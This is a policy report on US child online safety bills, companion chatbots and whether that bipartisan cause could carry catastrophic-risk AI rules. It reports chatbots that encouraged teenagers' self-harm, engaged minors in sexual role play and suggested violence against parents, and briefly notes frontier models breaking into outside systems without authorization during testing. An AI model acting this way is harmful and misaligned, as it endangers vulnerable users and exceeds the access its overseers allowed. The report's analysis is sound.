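# Child online safety as a bipartisan route to AI regulation in the United States

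## Online safety bills, companion chatbots and catastrophic risk: the background

Child online safety law in the United States requires internet companies to protect their younger users, usually those under 17 or 18, from harm on their services. Congress began in 1998 by regulating websites that collected children's data. Most bills from the past five years concern social media, and since 2025 lawmakers have extended them to AI chatbots. Both Republicans and Democrats vote for these bills, which is unusual in technology policy.

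A newer group of bills concerns catastrophic risk from AI, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. These bills have made much less progress in Congress than those on child safety. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Whether the popularity of child online safety can help the unpopular cause of regulating catastrophic risk depends a good deal on how the two kinds of rule work.

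### What a child online safety bill regulates

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), which the House of Representatives passed on June 29, 2026, is a useful example because it combines several kinds of regulation. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) describes two large measures and a dozen smaller ones, which together regulate product design, data and access by age.

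The design rules come from a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that has circulated in Congress since 2022. A "design feature" here is any part of a platform that will increase how often, how long or how actively minors use it. *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act Section by Section* (2024), a summary of the 2024 text from Senator Hickenlooper's office, gives nudges and personalized recommendation systems as examples. The House version would require platforms to start minors on the most restrictive settings, let them opt out of personalized recommendations and offer parental controls.

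The data rules come from COPPA 2.0, a bill that would update the 1998 children's privacy law. It would stop companies from using minors' personal information to target advertisements at them individually, and would give parents and teenagers a right to have that information deleted.

Access rules determine who can use a service. The SCREEN Act, another part of the package, would make pornographic websites check ages and turn minors away. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, from asking users to type in their birthday to inspecting a passport. KOSA expressly requires no age verification, but its duties apply once a platform knows, or should have known, that a user is a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, notes that some operators might verify ages anyway to be sure of complying.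 A design rule can therefore become an access rule that legislators did not vote for.

The House version of KOSA covers only services whose primary purpose is sharing user-generated content and whose users can find and follow one another. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time does not fit that description, so the package covers chatbots separately, in the SAFE BOTs Act.

### Companion chatbots

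A companion chatbot is an AI system that people use for continuing, human-like emotional or social conversation. Someone might return to the same character every evening for friendship, romance or comfort. Some companies build products for this purpose, and some people use general assistants the same way. According to the law firm ZwillGen, plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that chatbots facilitated suicide, fostered dependency or otherwise put engagement ahead of safety.

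California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Its reach depends on how broadly "capable" is read. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned, in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, that the definition might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes. If it also covers the big general-purpose assistants, this child-safety law binds some of the companies that train the most capable models. Otherwise, it mostly reaches smaller firms that use another company's model. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that SB 243 binds anyone who makes a covered chatbot available to users,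 not just the developer, so it does apply to those smaller firms.

Other states have followed. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots by August 2026. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks many of them copy ideas that had already failed for social media, such as age checks for every user and outright bans.

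### What catastrophic-risk rules require

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Laws define these companies by the computing power they use, their revenue or both, so the group is small.

Lawmakers have proposed duties for AI companies at each stage of a model's life. A company would first publish a safety plan describing how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Before releasing each model, it would test whether the model can break into a computer network, get around the people supervising it or help a novice make a biological weapon. If something went wrong, the company would have to report the incident to a government office by a deadline. Finally, an independent auditor would examine whether the company had met its obligations.

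California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws with such duties. The federal government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Lau and colleagues classify the accord as voluntary.

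Stricter federal versions exist as drafts. A House draft from June 2026 would require twice-yearly audits of four frontier companies, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would let the government stop the release of a model, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Both drafts would also override state AI laws.

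### The two kinds of rule side by side

| | Child online safety | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Minors who use the product | The public, including people who never touch the product |
| Companies bound | Platforms, websites, games and chatbot operators | A handful of frontier developers |
| Moment of the duty | Design of the product and its use by a minor | Training, testing and release of a model |
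| Evidence of harm | Injuries and deaths alleged in lawsuits, testimony from families, settlements | Test results and security incidents, with no mass-casualty event so far |

The last row probably explains most of the difference in political fortunes. Child-safety advocates can bring a bereaved parent to a hearing. They can also point to Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general in August 2026, in which the company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its platforms for teenagers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and a settlement is not a court's finding that a product caused an injury. Still, even a sceptic like Ambrose writes that recent child suicides and violent shootings establish a clear need for effective rules on chatbots.

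The evidence for catastrophic risk consists of warning signs. During September 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without authorization. Anthropic reported its fourth such case, and OpenAI's models had reached US and Australian government websites. These incidents show that developers do not fully control what their models do, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

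The breaches also show the limits of child-safety rules. They happened during testing, with no child or customer involved, so a law that applies when a minor opens an app would have required nothing of the company at that point.

The two columns overlap in places. The Youth AI Privacy Act, as Senator Ed Markey introduced it, included protections against using minors' personal data to train models, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy organization that endorsed the bill. That duty applies at the training stage, but its purpose is privacy. Both columns also include audits, but of different things. The KIDS Act's auditor would check how likely minors are to use a platform, what safeguards it offers and how it handles complaints, but would not test what a model can do.

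The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would enforce the KIDS Act, has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### How a bill becomes law

A member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and it goes to a committee. If the committee's chair wants to advance it, the committee holds a markup, a session at which members amend the text and vote on it. The bill can then go to the floor, where the whole chamber votes. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

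A House committee narrowly approved the KIDS Act in March 2026, and the committee's leading Republican and Democrat then agreed on a new text. The House passed it by 267 votes to 117 under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office. That was eleven votes more than it needed. The Senate has its own version of KOSA, with different wording on the point its sponsors care about most, and the two chambers must agree on a text before it can go to the president.

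A Congress lasts two years, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then in the next Congress. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. After November's elections, Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unless the Senate changes its rules, they will need at least four Republican votes for any ordinary bill, and then President Trump's signature. This makes a cause with support in both parties very valuable.

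States do not have to wait for any of this. Once a large state enacts a law, companies that want customers there have to comply. California's SB 243 passed its final votes by 33 to 3 and 59 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).

### Duty of care, preemption, carve-outs and vehicles

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent named harms, and a regulator or court can enforce it when a company fails to. The Senate's version of KOSA contains one, and its list of harms includes eating disorders. If a video app's recommendation system kept serving extreme dieting clips to a 14-year-old girl, the question would be whether the company took reasonable care when it designed the system, even if the app had broken no specific rule about dieting clips.

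Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A federal law can set a floor, which allows states to be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. The KIDS Act would set a floor. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) illustrates this with gaming laws. A state law that barred gaming platforms from limiting users' spending would probably be preempted because it contradicts the federal rule, while a state law that gave parents additional controls might well remain in force. The House draft of June 2026 would set a ceiling by preempting state laws on AI development for three years.

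A carve-out is a category of state law that a preemption proposal would leave in force. The KIDS Act, for example, expressly preserves state product liability law, so a family could still sue a platform in state court over a defective design.

A legislative vehicle is a bill likely enough to pass that members of Congress attach unrelated provisions, called riders, to it. The usual vehicle is the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Senate's version included a proposal by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin to let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms. A year earlier, a limit on the states' power to pass AI laws was the rider that threatened to be added to the defence bill, according to the AI Now Institute,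 a research group that opposes such limits.

### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

- **February 2022:** Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduce the first *Kids Online Safety Act* in the Senate.
- **July 2024:** The Senate passes KOSA by 91 votes to 3. The House never votes on it.
- **July 2025:** The Senate defeats a ten-year ban on state AI laws.
- **October 2025:** California enacts SB 243 on companion chatbots.
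- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **April 2026:** The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approves the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, as Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).
- **June 2026:** The White House offers Congress KOSA and other online safety measures in exchange for preemption of state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports. The House passes the KIDS Act.
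- **August 2026:** The Senate Commerce Committee approves KOSA, with its duty of care, and two chatbot bills by voice vote, according to its announcement, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.
- **September 2026:** AI companies disclose further breaches by their models and sign the voluntary accord with President Trump.
- **November and December 2026:** Democrats win both chambers. By December 1 their plans for AI legislation are still unclear.

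Advocates of AI regulation have an obvious reason to seek the support of a coalition that once won 91 votes in the Senate. It is unclear whether such coalitions can pass provisions that reduce catastrophic risk, or whether they stay united only on narrow consumer measures.

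## Who supports child-safety rules for AI, and why both parties do

Republicans and Democrats vote for the same child-safety bills for reasons that only partly overlap, and those reasons matter to anyone who hopes they will also vote for further AI regulation. Seven senators explained their reasons on September 16, 2025, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing chaired by Republican Josh Hawley, with Richard Durbin as the leading Democrat. Three parents testified about their sons, two of whom had killed themselves after months of conversation with a chatbot. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), is probably the best single record of how this coalition works.

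### The cases that moved lawmakers

In August 2025, leaked internal guidelines from Meta showed that its chatbots were allowed to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. On August 25, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. Two Republicans, from Tennessee and South Carolina, and two Democrats, from Illinois and North Carolina, led the group, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) release *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). In the letter, the attorneys general called "Don't hurt kids" an "easy bright line" and promised to hold the companies accountable for their decisions (NAAG, 2025).

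*Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), from the Tennessee Attorney General's office, lists the thirteen companies that received the states' demand. Some make companion apps, such as Replika and Chai AI. Others, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are frontier developers. The attorneys general treated them all alike, as firms selling products that children use.

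Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, was 14 when he died in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, told senators that he had spent his last months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users converse with invented characters. Some posed as romantic partners or licensed psychotherapists, she said, and the conversations included sexual role play. When he wrote about suicide, the app did not refer him to a person who could help or alert an adult. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in the fall of 2024. When she testified, she had not read her son's last messages, because the company claimed them as trade secrets. The company had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, an argument the court had so far rejected. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle.

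Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework. His father, Matthew, says Adam came to confide in it, and that over six months it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. ChatGPT referred him to a suicide hotline several times, but the conversations continued. When Adam wanted to leave a sign that his family would notice, ChatGPT discouraged him. Matthew believes a different answer would have kept his son alive. The family sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (O'Brien, 2025, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'*, Associated Press).

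Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what a product did. Most claims about what technology does to children rest on surveys and correlations, but here senators could read sentences from the logs on a poster. The logs are weaker evidence of why a teenager died, because nobody can know what would have happened in those six months without the chatbot. A plaintiff's testimony also gives only one side of a lawsuit.

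Raine also accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat its competitors to market. The charge is equally relevant to the debate about catastrophic risk because, if he is right, the tests for other dangers presumably suffered too. His one request was that OpenAI guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o.

The third parent, from East Texas, testified as Jane Doe. Her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI when the app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. He stopped eating, began to cut himself and attacked her when she took his phone. Doe found chats in which the bots had encouraged the self-harm, blamed his parents for it and described killing them as an understandable response to limits on screen time. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified. Character.AI had forced her claim into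 private arbitration, under a contract that capped its liability at $100.

Two days later, Hawley demanded documents on chatbot policy from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

### Why Republicans and Democrats agree

Hawley's main concern was parental authority. Doe had set screen-time limits, used parental controls and kept her son off social media, so her parenting was hard to fault. Hawley, who mentioned having three young children, spent much of his time on what the bot had written about religion. Doe's son had stopped going to church, and in one chat the bot wrote that Christians ignore ugly passages in the Bible. Hawley described this as an attempt to "question your authority as a parent".

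Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who leads KOSA in the Senate, argued that children have protections offline that they lack online. She said it is illegal to sell a child alcohol or take one to a strip club, and the police will arrest an owner who allows it, but online "it's like the Wild West". Republicans repeatedly raised sexual content, the part of the problem that most resembles things conservatives already want to ban.

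Hawley and Blackburn also distrust the companies. Hawley closed by asking whether "we the people" or "we the corporations" would rule the country. Blackburn called Meta's spokesmen chickens and twice read out her office telephone number so that Mark Zuckerberg could call. Some of this distrust comes from a belief that Democrats do not share, that technology companies silence the right. According to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn's own draft AI law would protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" from exploitation, abuse and censorship.

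The Democrats argued more in terms of product liability. Richard Blumenthal, the other leader of KOSA, said that AI is a product "like a toaster or an automobile except it's intangible", and that a driver isn't to blame for hitting a tree if the car's brakes are defective. Durbin recalled fighting tobacco companies and said that a quarter of schoolchildren smoked then, compared with fewer than 5 percent now. His AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their systems cause. Amy Klobuchar asked about emotional dependence and chatbots that pose as doctors. Peter Welch focused almost entirely on profit, which he called unconscionable when it comes at children's expense.

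The parties' reasons overlap. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, talked mostly about mental health, citing the share of high-school girls who consider suicide. Hawley ended up sounding like Durbin, a former trial lawyer, when he said he wanted to open "the courthouse door" to victims and that the companies would not change until they had to face a jury.

Liability is probably the easiest policy for the two parties to agree on, because they can support it without agreeing on which content is bad or writing each other's complaints into the statute. A Republican may expect juries to punish companies for sexual role play, while a Democrat may expect juries to punish them for fostering dependence. Liability also doesn't require a new federal agency, which many Republicans would resist.

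Durbin said child safety is "one of the few issues that unites a very diverse caucus" on the Judiciary Committee because families come and tell their stories, which makes a distant issue feel close. That explanation is plausible, and the stories also set the agenda. Nobody at the hearing spoke of biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

Blumenthal came closest to arguing for broad AI regulation at the hearing when he mentioned a "comprehensive framework" that he and Hawley had drawn up to deal with a range of dangers from AI. But he said that what the parents described "demands action on its own as a separate issue", either inside KOSA or in another bill. Blumenthal wants both kinds of rule and kept them separate here, though one remark at a hearing does not settle a legislative strategy.

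Conservative support also has a limit. *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative Daily Signal, describes parents as overwhelmed and counts hundreds of child-safety bills in 27 states in the first half of 2026. It treats winning the AI race with China as a priority alongside protecting children, and says Congress may override state laws if it offers strong enough federal protections in return. A Republican with both priorities can consistently vote for a rule that stops a chatbot from flirting with a 13-year-old, since it would do little to slow the US in that race, but not for a rule that delays the release of a frontier model, which might slow it much more.

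Democrats have fewer such reservations. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts argues that voters backed limits on AI in the 2026 midterms and that the party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).

### The organisations behind the bills

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, apps and games for families, supplied many of the hearing's numbers. It reaches more than 150 million parents and educators, according to *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025). Its staff and Stanford Medicine researchers tested chatbots while posing as teenagers. They described eating disorders and suicidal plans to Meta AI from accounts registered to 14-year-olds. Even when a prompt obviously referred to suicide, Torney told the senators, only about one in five conversations led to appropriate help. He said that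 when the group shared its findings with Meta, the company's crisis-communications team replied but its safety team did not.

Frontier developers test for dangerous abilities in much the same way, by writing a harmful request and recording what the model does. The legal obstacles are similar too. Torney complained in written answers to Senator Chris Coons (*Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, 2025) that the companies' terms of service leave independent testers unsure of their legal position. An outside researcher testing whether a model would help with a cyberattack would also have to accept such terms.

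Religious and family-policy groups work mostly with Republicans. Hawley entered into the record a survey on AI from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Blackburn's AI draft, which includes KOSA, has a more unusual mix of supporters. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes both Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, and the Authors Guild, which represents writers. Davis liked the prospect of one national rule in place of fifty state ones, which shows that an endorsement of a large bill may have nothing to do with its child-safety provisions.

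After the hearing, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported growing common ground between child-safety advocates and AI safety groups, which worry about catastrophe. Public First, which takes money from Anthropic, is the best-funded AI safety group in politics. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, says Public First's network believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that both parties have to treat the issue as their own. Brad Carson, who speaks for Public First, also helped found Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington.

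| Group | Where it starts from | Position on rules for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who testified | The deaths and injuries of their own children | Doe asked for testing and outside certification before release, Raine for the withdrawal of an unsafe model |
| Common Sense Media | Tests of chatbots through teenage accounts | Wants mandatory testing and reporting of failures, above all where minors have access |
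| American Psychological Association | Research on adolescent development | None in its testimony, which dealt with privacy, deepfakes, disclosure and false therapists |
| Public First | Danger from advanced AI | Wants binding rules for frontier developers now |
| Future of Life Institute | Danger from advanced AI | Called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| Encode | Young people's interest in how AI develops | Co-sponsored California's 2025 law on frontier developers |

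Child-safety demands overlap with broader AI regulation on testing. Doe, who had no evident interest in AI policy before her son fell ill, asked Congress for "safety testing and third-party certification for AI products before they're released". Read literally, that is stricter than anything the United States now requires of a frontier developer. The parents meant tests of how chatbots treat children, and a bill could require only those. But they had accepted the principle that an outsider should examine a model before its release, which is the principle industry has resisted most.

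The witnesses also agreed that states should be free to regulate AI. Torney asked Congress to protect their right to make their own AI policies. Klobuchar asked whether anyone on the panel thought it was a good idea to stop states from regulating AI, and nobody did. Groups that want state laws on frontier models also need states to keep that right.

Child-safety groups are not necessarily reliable allies on catastrophic risk, because a group focused only on child safety has no reason to hold out for provisions on catastrophic risk. In January 2026, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure, which suggests that it will work with a frontier developer when that gets children's rules written.

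### The objections

Civil-liberties groups make the most serious case against these bills. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation have both opposed KOSA. They argue that a duty of care gives a platform reason to remove any lawful material that a regulator might later call harmful, because deleting a post is far cheaper than facing a lawsuit. The material most at risk is what some adults do not want teenagers to see, including information about sexuality and gender. For a gay teenager in a hostile home, that information may be the only help available. Age checks also stop people from reading anonymously, because a site that must identify minors has to check adults too.

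Several LGBTQ organisations, including GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, dropped their opposition to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2024, after its sponsors removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care. This suggests that their objection was partly about who would enforce the bill, and that changing its text could partly address their concerns.

At the hearing Blumenthal denied that the issue was censorship, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said the problem was the products' functions, not their content. This is a fair answer for social media, because a legislator can restrict notifications or beauty filters without regulating what anyone posts. It works less well for chatbots, where the product is text and the harm lies largely in what the text says. Hawley's questions illustrate the difficulty. His posters presented a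 chatbot urging a boy to hurt himself and a chatbot criticising the Bible as parts of the same abuse. No adult would defend the first, but a great many adults criticise the Bible themselves, so grouping the two gives people who fear how a future regulator might interpret "harm" a reason for concern.

Libertarians object to regulation as such. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Cowardice* (2026) accuses Blackburn of a timid, European view of technology that would deny Americans the benefits of AI. The Cato Institute has taken a calmer line since the midterms. Its *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive President Trump's veto, and sees this as an opening for light rules aimed at core concerns. If Cato reads the president correctly, the threat of a veto puts pressure on the new Congress to write narrow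 bills, whatever it would prefer.

Companies seldom argue against child safety directly. Meta was invited to the hearing but sent nobody, and Altman published an article on teenage safety that same morning. According to Hawley and Blumenthal, companies usually argue that parents should supervise their children and that better filters are technically hard to build. Raine answered the second point by noting that ChatGPT already refuses some political topics, so it could refuse this one.

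*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes technology companies trying to word state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. This may threaten the use of child safety as a route to AI regulation more than open opposition would. If a bill exempted general-purpose assistants, it would not cover the frontier developers, but every legislator could still call it child protection.

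### What the polls measure

The public is more worried about losing control of AI than Congress's record suggests. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of US adults, and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives the figures. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important that the government keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

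Republicans and Democrats share the worry. Although 67 percent of respondents disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, few thought either party had an advantage in dealing with it, which makes the issue easier for both parties to vote on.

Poll results on a subject this new depend heavily on wording. In the same month, another poll found that only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast (Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*). In October, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems that surpass people at nearly everything (Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). That is a more drastic position than any bill in Congress takes.

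Poll questions about "keeping AI under human control" come about as close as any to the purpose of catastrophic-risk rules, but the phrase mentions no specific law or drawback, and people may interpret it in many ways. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press was thinking mainly about self-driving trucks and his job. The fact that eight in ten Americans support human control of AI therefore doesn't mean that they endorse audits of frontier developers.

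A fair comparison between support for human control of AI and support for protecting children would ask the same people about both kinds of rule in the same words. AP-NORC compared human control with jobs, the environment, economic growth, innovation and China, but not with child safety. The polling that Common Sense Media brought to the Senate measured exposure to AI rather than support for any particular law. It found that three in four teenagers had used AI companions and that only 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI, which explains why a senator's constituents might care.

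If eight in ten adults already want the government to keep AI under control and bills to do that still stall, the bills are not stalling for lack of public support. The difference is more likely how strongly people feel about an issue and who shows up to argue for it. A voter can agree with a pollster about superintelligence and never think of it again, whereas Garcia told the senators that she raises companion chatbots with every pediatrician and therapist she meets.

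### Child safety and AI money in the 2026 elections

Candidates in 2026 used child safety as one of several arguments against technology companies, and usually not the main one. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that Democrats attacked the industry in paid advertising in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It had found two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Protecting children was one of the themes, but the most common ones linked Big Tech and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to continue these attacks, so it has an interest in making the total look impressive, but no obvious reason to understate the role of child safety.

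Among Republicans, Marsha Blackburn put child online safety near the centre of her campaign for governor of Tennessee. One of her advertisements, in *Marsha Blackburn Releases Latest TV Ad in Race for Tennessee Governor* (2026), combines Trump's praise, a fight against a state income tax and the line that she "took on Big Tech to protect our kids online". Another, *Bell To Bell* (2026), promises classrooms without phones. Neither mentions AI. Child online safety evidently fits with low taxes and loyalty to the president in an appeal to Republican voters, and it is hard to imagine independent audits being advertised the same way.

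The AI industry funded both sides in these elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light rules and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Public First opposes Leading the Future. By Gage's count, the industry side spent $27.9 million and the groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million.

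The advertisements this spending paid for often did not mention AI, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns published by the investigative group Bellingcat. Both networks praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. Public First's nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic and passed about $24 million to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not go towards elections. If the nonprofit kept to that condition, other donors must have paid for the campaigning.

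The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of the state's law on frontier AI developers, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so neither network clearly won.

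In November, the Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law. Its Republicans mostly lost, with Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the exception. Gage concludes that backing Republicans who distrust Big Tech did not work this year, but warns that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the money. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races. In an NBC exit poll, by contrast, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but because the question combined the two, voters angry only about their electricity bills would also have said yes.

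Tomorrow Together, a group of Democrats who favour AI regulation, spent $2.5 million on advertisements against Republican Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*), and both lost. The group helped to defeat Husted even though he had sponsored a bill to protect children from companion chatbots. Other Republicans may now see less reason to sponsor such bills, and Democrats will still need some of their votes in the new Senate.

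## The Kids Online Safety Act: from a 91–3 Senate vote to two rival bills

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has had Republican votes from the start but still isn't law. The Senate passed an earlier version 91–3 in July 2024, and about three-quarters of senators now sponsor the bill. In June 2026 the House passed a package containing an act of the same name, which two of the Senate bill's leading supporters had tried to stop on the Friday before the vote.

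### What the Senate bill requires

KOSA applies to social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors (anyone under 17) use or are reasonably likely to use. The 2025 text exempts email, internet providers, schools, libraries, news sites, nonprofits and business software, among others. The bill defines social media as a service that is predominantly a forum for user posts, so it probably doesn't cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Senators have written separate bills for chatbots.

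The duty of care is one long sentence. Whenever a platform creates or introduces a design feature, it would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent and reduce seven groups of harms to minors:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
- depression and anxiety, if the symptoms are objectively verifiable and related to compulsive use
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use
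- physical violence, or online harassment bad enough to affect a major part of a minor's life
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, cannabis, alcohol or gambling
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

The duty would apply only where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the design feature contributed to it. A platform would not have to stop a minor from deliberately searching for something, or from reading about how to prevent or reduce the listed harms.

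The bill leaves "reasonable care" undefined, much as ordinary negligence law does, so its meaning would develop case by case. Supporters like this because the duty would cover features that nobody has invented yet, while companies dislike it because they could not be sure in advance what would satisfy the duty.

Besides the duty of care, KOSA requires specific safeguards when a platform knows that a user is a minor or when circumstances make it fairly obvious. The platform must provide controls over who can contact the user, infinite scrolling and autoplay, personalised recommendations, and location sharing. Each control starts at the most protective setting the platform offers unless a parent changes it. For children under 13, parental tools such as limits on time and spending are also on by default. The duty of care doesn't depend on knowing a user's age, so a platform could breach it without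 having identified any particular user as a minor.

The FTC would enforce all of this. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards but not over the duty of care. KOSA gives parents no new right to sue, so a family whose child was harmed would still depend on state law. The effect of any federal bill on state law therefore matters a great deal to these families.

### Why 91 votes were not enough in 2024

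The Senate passed KOSA on July 30, 2024, in a package with the children's privacy bill COPPA 2.0. Senate leaders put the package into an unrelated bill, S. 2073, the Eliminate Useless Reports Act, by replacing its text, which dealt with outdated reports that federal agencies send to Congress. Both chambers had already acted on S. 2073, so opponents had fewer opportunities to delay a vote. Senate floor time must be very scarce if a bill with 91 votes needed this procedure.

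Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and the Republicans Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah cast the three votes against the bill. Wyden and Paul both distrusted the officials who would decide what counted as harm. Wyden feared that officials could use the bill against encryption, anonymity, and information for gay and transgender teenagers. Paul thought that the bill defined mental-health harms too vaguely and that platforms would remove lawful speech to protect themselves.

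The same distrust stopped the bill in the House, where many Republicans did not want to give the FTC, then under a Democratic president, broad power over what platforms recommend. A House committee approved a narrower version in September 2024. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the aim but worried that the text would regulate speech too broadly, and he never scheduled a vote. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, called on House Republican leaders to end their "blockade" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Pushes House Republican Leadership to End Blockage of Kids Privacy Legislation*).

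By then the sponsors had already narrowed KOSA once. They had removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care and tied the duty to design features instead of to content in general. These changes satisfied several LGBTQ organisations but not House Republicans, who if anything objected more because the FTC alone would now enforce the duty.

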